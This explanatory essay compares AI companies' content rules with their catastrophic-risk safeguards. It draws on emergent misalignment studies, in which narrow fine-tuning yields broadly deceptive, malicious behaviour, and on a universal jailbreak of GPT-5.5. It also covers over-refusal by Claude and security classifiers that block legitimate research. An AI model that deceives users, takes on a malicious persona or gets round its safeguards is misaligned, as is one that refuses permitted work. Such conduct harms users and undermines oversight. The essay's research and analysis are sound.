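Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It is one way companies change what their models will say. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes two unwanted effects that are easy to confuse. One is a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests, which even a small amount of harmless training data can cause. The other is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

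Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers have found the same effect with other kinds of bad training data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data and compared it with the original:

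| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 40.7% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 |
| Honesty score on the MASK test | 56.3% | 46.2% |

The researchers undid part of the damage without retraining the model, by pushing its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. This cut the misaligned share to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. Honesty rose above its original level.

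A control experiment by Betley and colleagues is more relevant to content rules. They fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code, but presented it as material for a security course. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the broad misalignment largely disappeared. In this version the user requested flawed code for teaching, whereas in the original the model slipped flaws into the work of someone who hadn't asked for them. The spread of misalignment seems to depend more on the apparent intention behind the examples than on their subject.

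The 2026 study also proposes a mechanism. At each step, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. They found a few directions in that space, shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training data, that existed before any fine-tuning and seemed to encode a malicious persona. To remove one direction *v* (of length 1) from the model's internal state *h*, they subtract the part of *h* that points along it:

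*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. If this explanation is right, narrow training strengthens a pattern already in the model that affects hundreds of kinds of bad behaviour, rather than teaching the model each one separately.

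Training a model to allow more lawful content resembles the security course more than the original experiment. An adult who asks for an erotic story gets what they asked for, and neither the request nor the answer is meant to hurt anyone. Satire may be unkind to a politician, but it is an ordinary use of language. Betley and colleagues also tested a model trained to accept harmful requests. It complied with more of them than the model trained on insecure code did, but showed far less broad misalignment. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that training a model to write erotic scenes would make it more likely to deceive its users or attack a power grid.

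Some of the content that companies allowed is less innocent. A model trained to undress a stranger in a photograph, or to make a lonely user feel guilty for leaving, would learn from examples in which it harms someone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment instead of diluting it, so a company shouldn't assume that a few such examples in each of several areas are safe. This would be a greater concern for xAI than for OpenAI, since xAI stopped telling the staff who trained Grok to skip sexual material. But xAI also shaped its companions through standing instructions, which can make a chatbot act jealous in one product without changing the underlying model.

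The experiments have other limits. Researchers usually fine-tune a model on bad examples alone, whereas a company that relaxes a rule also trains its model to keep refusing weapon requests. Results change substantially when a different judge marks the same answers or researchers move the threshold for calling an answer misaligned, according to work cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. A model that has only become less capable may look malicious on the usual tests. To reduce this problem, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one and reports capability, coherence and refusals separately.

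The damage is also uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a narrowly trained model went wrong on some questions much more than on others. They tried different training schedules to produce a model that learned the narrow task without the broader harm, but found no convincing example. They could, however, use the model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict which questions it would later answer badly. A company might be able to use such predictions to decide what to test before it changes a rule.

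Weakened refusals are the more realistic danger for companies that relax content rules, because even harmless training data can cause them. They are also easier to detect, since a company can repeat its tests on dangerous biology and hacking after every retraining. OpenAI says it built automated tests for this purpose because it now updates models more often.

### Tighter limits on biology and hacking

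In September 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ban on campaign content and tightened its rules on hacking and weapons. The new policy forbade using Claude to help develop CBRN weapons or high-yield explosives, where the old one had a more general ban on weapons. The version in force since November 2026 prohibits work on such weapons and their means of delivery, as well as changes that would make biological or chemical agents more dangerous. Anthropic says this revision draws on new patterns of misuse it saw over the previous year, including in weapons development.

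Anthropic allows security research on computers with the owner's permission but forbids breaking into them without it. Its classifiers can't always determine whether the owner agreed, so they sometimes block legitimate work. Under the new policy, a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Security firms and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards. Biology tests in 2026 showed that Claude may refuse most of a researcher's questions without such an exemption.

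OpenAI set out its safeguards for biology in June 2025 and later applied biological-risk blocking to its image generator. By April 2026, SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, had judged that GPT-5.5 could help with practical problems in a virology laboratory at a level above that of experts. OpenAI offered rewards to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for the model's biology protections, meaning a single method that defeats them across many requests.

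Anthropic and OpenAI at first handled the risk of hacking very differently. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because of what it could do in a cyberattack. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was about as capable, and relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests from anyone the company hadn't vetted. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed this, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the safeguards worked.

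In the same month Sam Altman suggested, while discussing Mythos, that "fear-based marketing" was an effective way to justify keeping control of AI in a few hands. Four months later his own company was restricting a model for similar reasons:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking |
| 7 August | Split its Daybreak programme for approved security professionals into two levels of access |
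| 18 August | Said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and had paused some training |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra to the public with stronger safeguards |

OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. For its most capable models, it made continuous monitoring mandatory during part of their training, which required about 20% more computing. Axios reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI conceded the limits on Astra would block some legitimate defensive work.

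OpenAI became stricter about hacking, but it also released Astra, a model with Critical cyber capabilities, 28 days after first suspecting that it had reached that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates that suspicion to the night before the post appeared. The speed could mean that most of the protections already existed, or that the company was in a hurry. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, so the new safeguards did not lead it to withhold the model.

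Vetted access lets companies relax the rules only for approved users. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders access to general models for finding and fixing flaws. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and provides models trained specifically for security work, including testing whether attacks would succeed on systems whose owners have agreed to the tests. Anthropic made a similar division on 9 November 2026 by releasing one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

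OpenAI gave much the same justification for adult mode, which was meant to relax a rule for people whose circumstances made that safe. But the company checks defenders more carefully, approving each one individually, whereas its age prediction at one point treated about 12% of minors as adults. That error rate helped make adult mode hard to defend, and no sensible company would accept a rate close to it for a tool that breaks into computers.

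### Persuasion and the clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI loosened its framework, in part by no longer tracking persuasion as a risk, which the first version had done. Fortune (2025) described the change as a move from mandatory to voluntary testing of whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI said it would instead handle the risk through the Model Spec, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

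OpenAI didn't say which of its five criteria persuasion failed. Propaganda usually works slowly, so it would be hard to call the harm instantaneous. Persuasive chatbots can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with one led people to question conspiracy theories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) nevertheless called the removal of persuasion the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". He had praised the first version for including it, partly because other companies' frameworks left it out. He also objected to defending only against dangers that a company can describe in detail beforehand.

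OpenAI relies partly on its content rules to prevent severe harm from persuasion. If it relaxed its ban on campaigning, as Anthropic did, a model skilled at mass persuasion would face fewer limits, and none of the three tracked categories would cover the risk. OpenAI has so far kept the ban, and a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, lists harmful manipulation as a risk alongside hacking, CBRN weapons and loss of control.

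The other change lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions make the clause less permissive than it sounds. A company that may loosen its safeguards only while keeping them stricter than its rival's can't start a race to weaken them, and two companies bound by the same promise couldn't keep undercutting each other. But the least careful developer sets the limit. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards almost to the level of a reckless rival's and still keep its promise, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the overall risk had grown.

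The outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the whole document was too vague about how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards to be "much of a commitment". It also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model. Sixteen months later, OpenAI suspected that it had such a model and decided to rewrite the framework, because most of the text dated from 2023 and no longer suited its models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the rewrite to Astra and to the break-in, neither of which had anything to do with erotica, satire or images.

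### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy set out capability levels and the safety measures each one required, and that the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put those measures in place. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" when its models outpaced its safety measures, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

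The new policy requires detailed safety goals and regular reports that quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But any company is free to do that, and the old policy had value because it promised a pause. A later revision that month let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. This gives people outside management some power to check the company's judgement, but not to stop a release.

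Anthropic also had a practical reason to move away from fixed thresholds. Two weeks before the rewrite, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. A promise to pause at a threshold is hard to keep if nobody can tell where the threshold is. That difficulty could justify better risk measurement or a more cautious threshold, but it doesn't by itself justify dropping the promise. Anthropic also cited competition, which suggests that the difficulty of measurement wasn't its only reason.

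In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. This is the most convincing form of the precedent argument, but it rests on a broken safety commitment and doesn't involve a content rule.

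Anthropic had also relaxed its policy before the rewrite. In May 2025, the month it introduced ASL-3, it stopped requiring the standard's security measures to protect against sophisticated insiders in general. Previously, it had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company called the revision minor. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors", so both companies now address rivals' conduct in their frameworks.

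The best evidence that competition has weakened a standard on catastrophic risk therefore comes from Anthropic, which bans erotic chat altogether. Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason, which OpenAI never did for adult mode. In February 2026, people who treated permissive content as a warning sign would have focused on the wrong company.

### xAI and the comparison between companies

xAI comes closest to the pattern that critics fear. It published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025, covering biological and chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. As a safeguard against loss of control, it required its models to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, the honesty test in the Llama experiment. If xAI counts dishonesty as the remainder of that honesty score, the ordinary Llama model would have passed at 43.7%. The version corrupted with bad financial data would have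 failed, but only narrowly, at 53.8%. A test that a model can pass while lying in more than two cases out of five offers little assurance about loss of control.

In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, gave xAI a D for safety overall, compared with a C for OpenAI and a C+ for Anthropic. The grades are now more than a year old and predate the published framework. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, but it graded every company by the same criteria, and the D is consistent with the size of xAI's AI safety team, which had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could hardly have given proper attention to sexual images, let alone to biological weapons as well, so a shortage of staff may have weakened both kinds of safeguard at xAI.

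The companies compare as follows:

| Company | Content permissiveness | Safeguards against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Low: bans all sexually explicit content, but has allowed honest campaign material since 2025 | Strong: strict filters on biology and vetted access for hacking, but no longer promises to pause |
| OpenAI | Medium: allows erotica on paper but shelved adult mode, and still bans campaigning | Fairly strong: added protections for Astra, but released it within weeks and relaxed its framework in 2025 |
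| xAI | High: offers permissive modes, and restricted edits of real people only after the January 2026 scandal | Weak in 2025: a lenient honesty threshold and a very small safety team |
| Mistral | High: near the top of SpeechMap's ranking | Apparently weak on biology: its model refused 0.6% of research prompts, including very few borderline ones |

The table seems to give the critics only limited support. The more permissive companies have weaker safeguards, but with just Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the rankings on content and safeguards would match by chance one time in six. Adding Mistral strengthens the match slightly, although its low refusal rate on research questions is weak evidence about its safeguards as a whole. Another reader could also reasonably rank the companies differently, because the entries combine rules, tests and staffing.

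A common cause could explain the pattern equally well. A company that sells mainly to businesses has reason to avoid both embarrassing content and dangerous accidents. Elon Musk reportedly sees safety measures as censorship, and an owner with that view might neglect every kind of safeguard. In neither case would a looser rule on erotica have weakened the protection against biological weapons, and banning erotica wouldn't strengthen it. Permissive content rules could still be a useful hint about a company's general attitude to safety.

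Comparing a company with its own past avoids part of this problem, because owners and customers vary less within one company over time than they do between companies. OpenAI loosened the Model Spec in February 2025 and its framework two months later, which fits the critics' theory. In 2026, though, it strengthened its protections against hacking while keeping the Model Spec's permissive wording. Anthropic relaxed its campaign rules and tightened its weapons rules in the same document. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause and two days later refused the Pentagon's terms, at the risk of losing the government as a customer.
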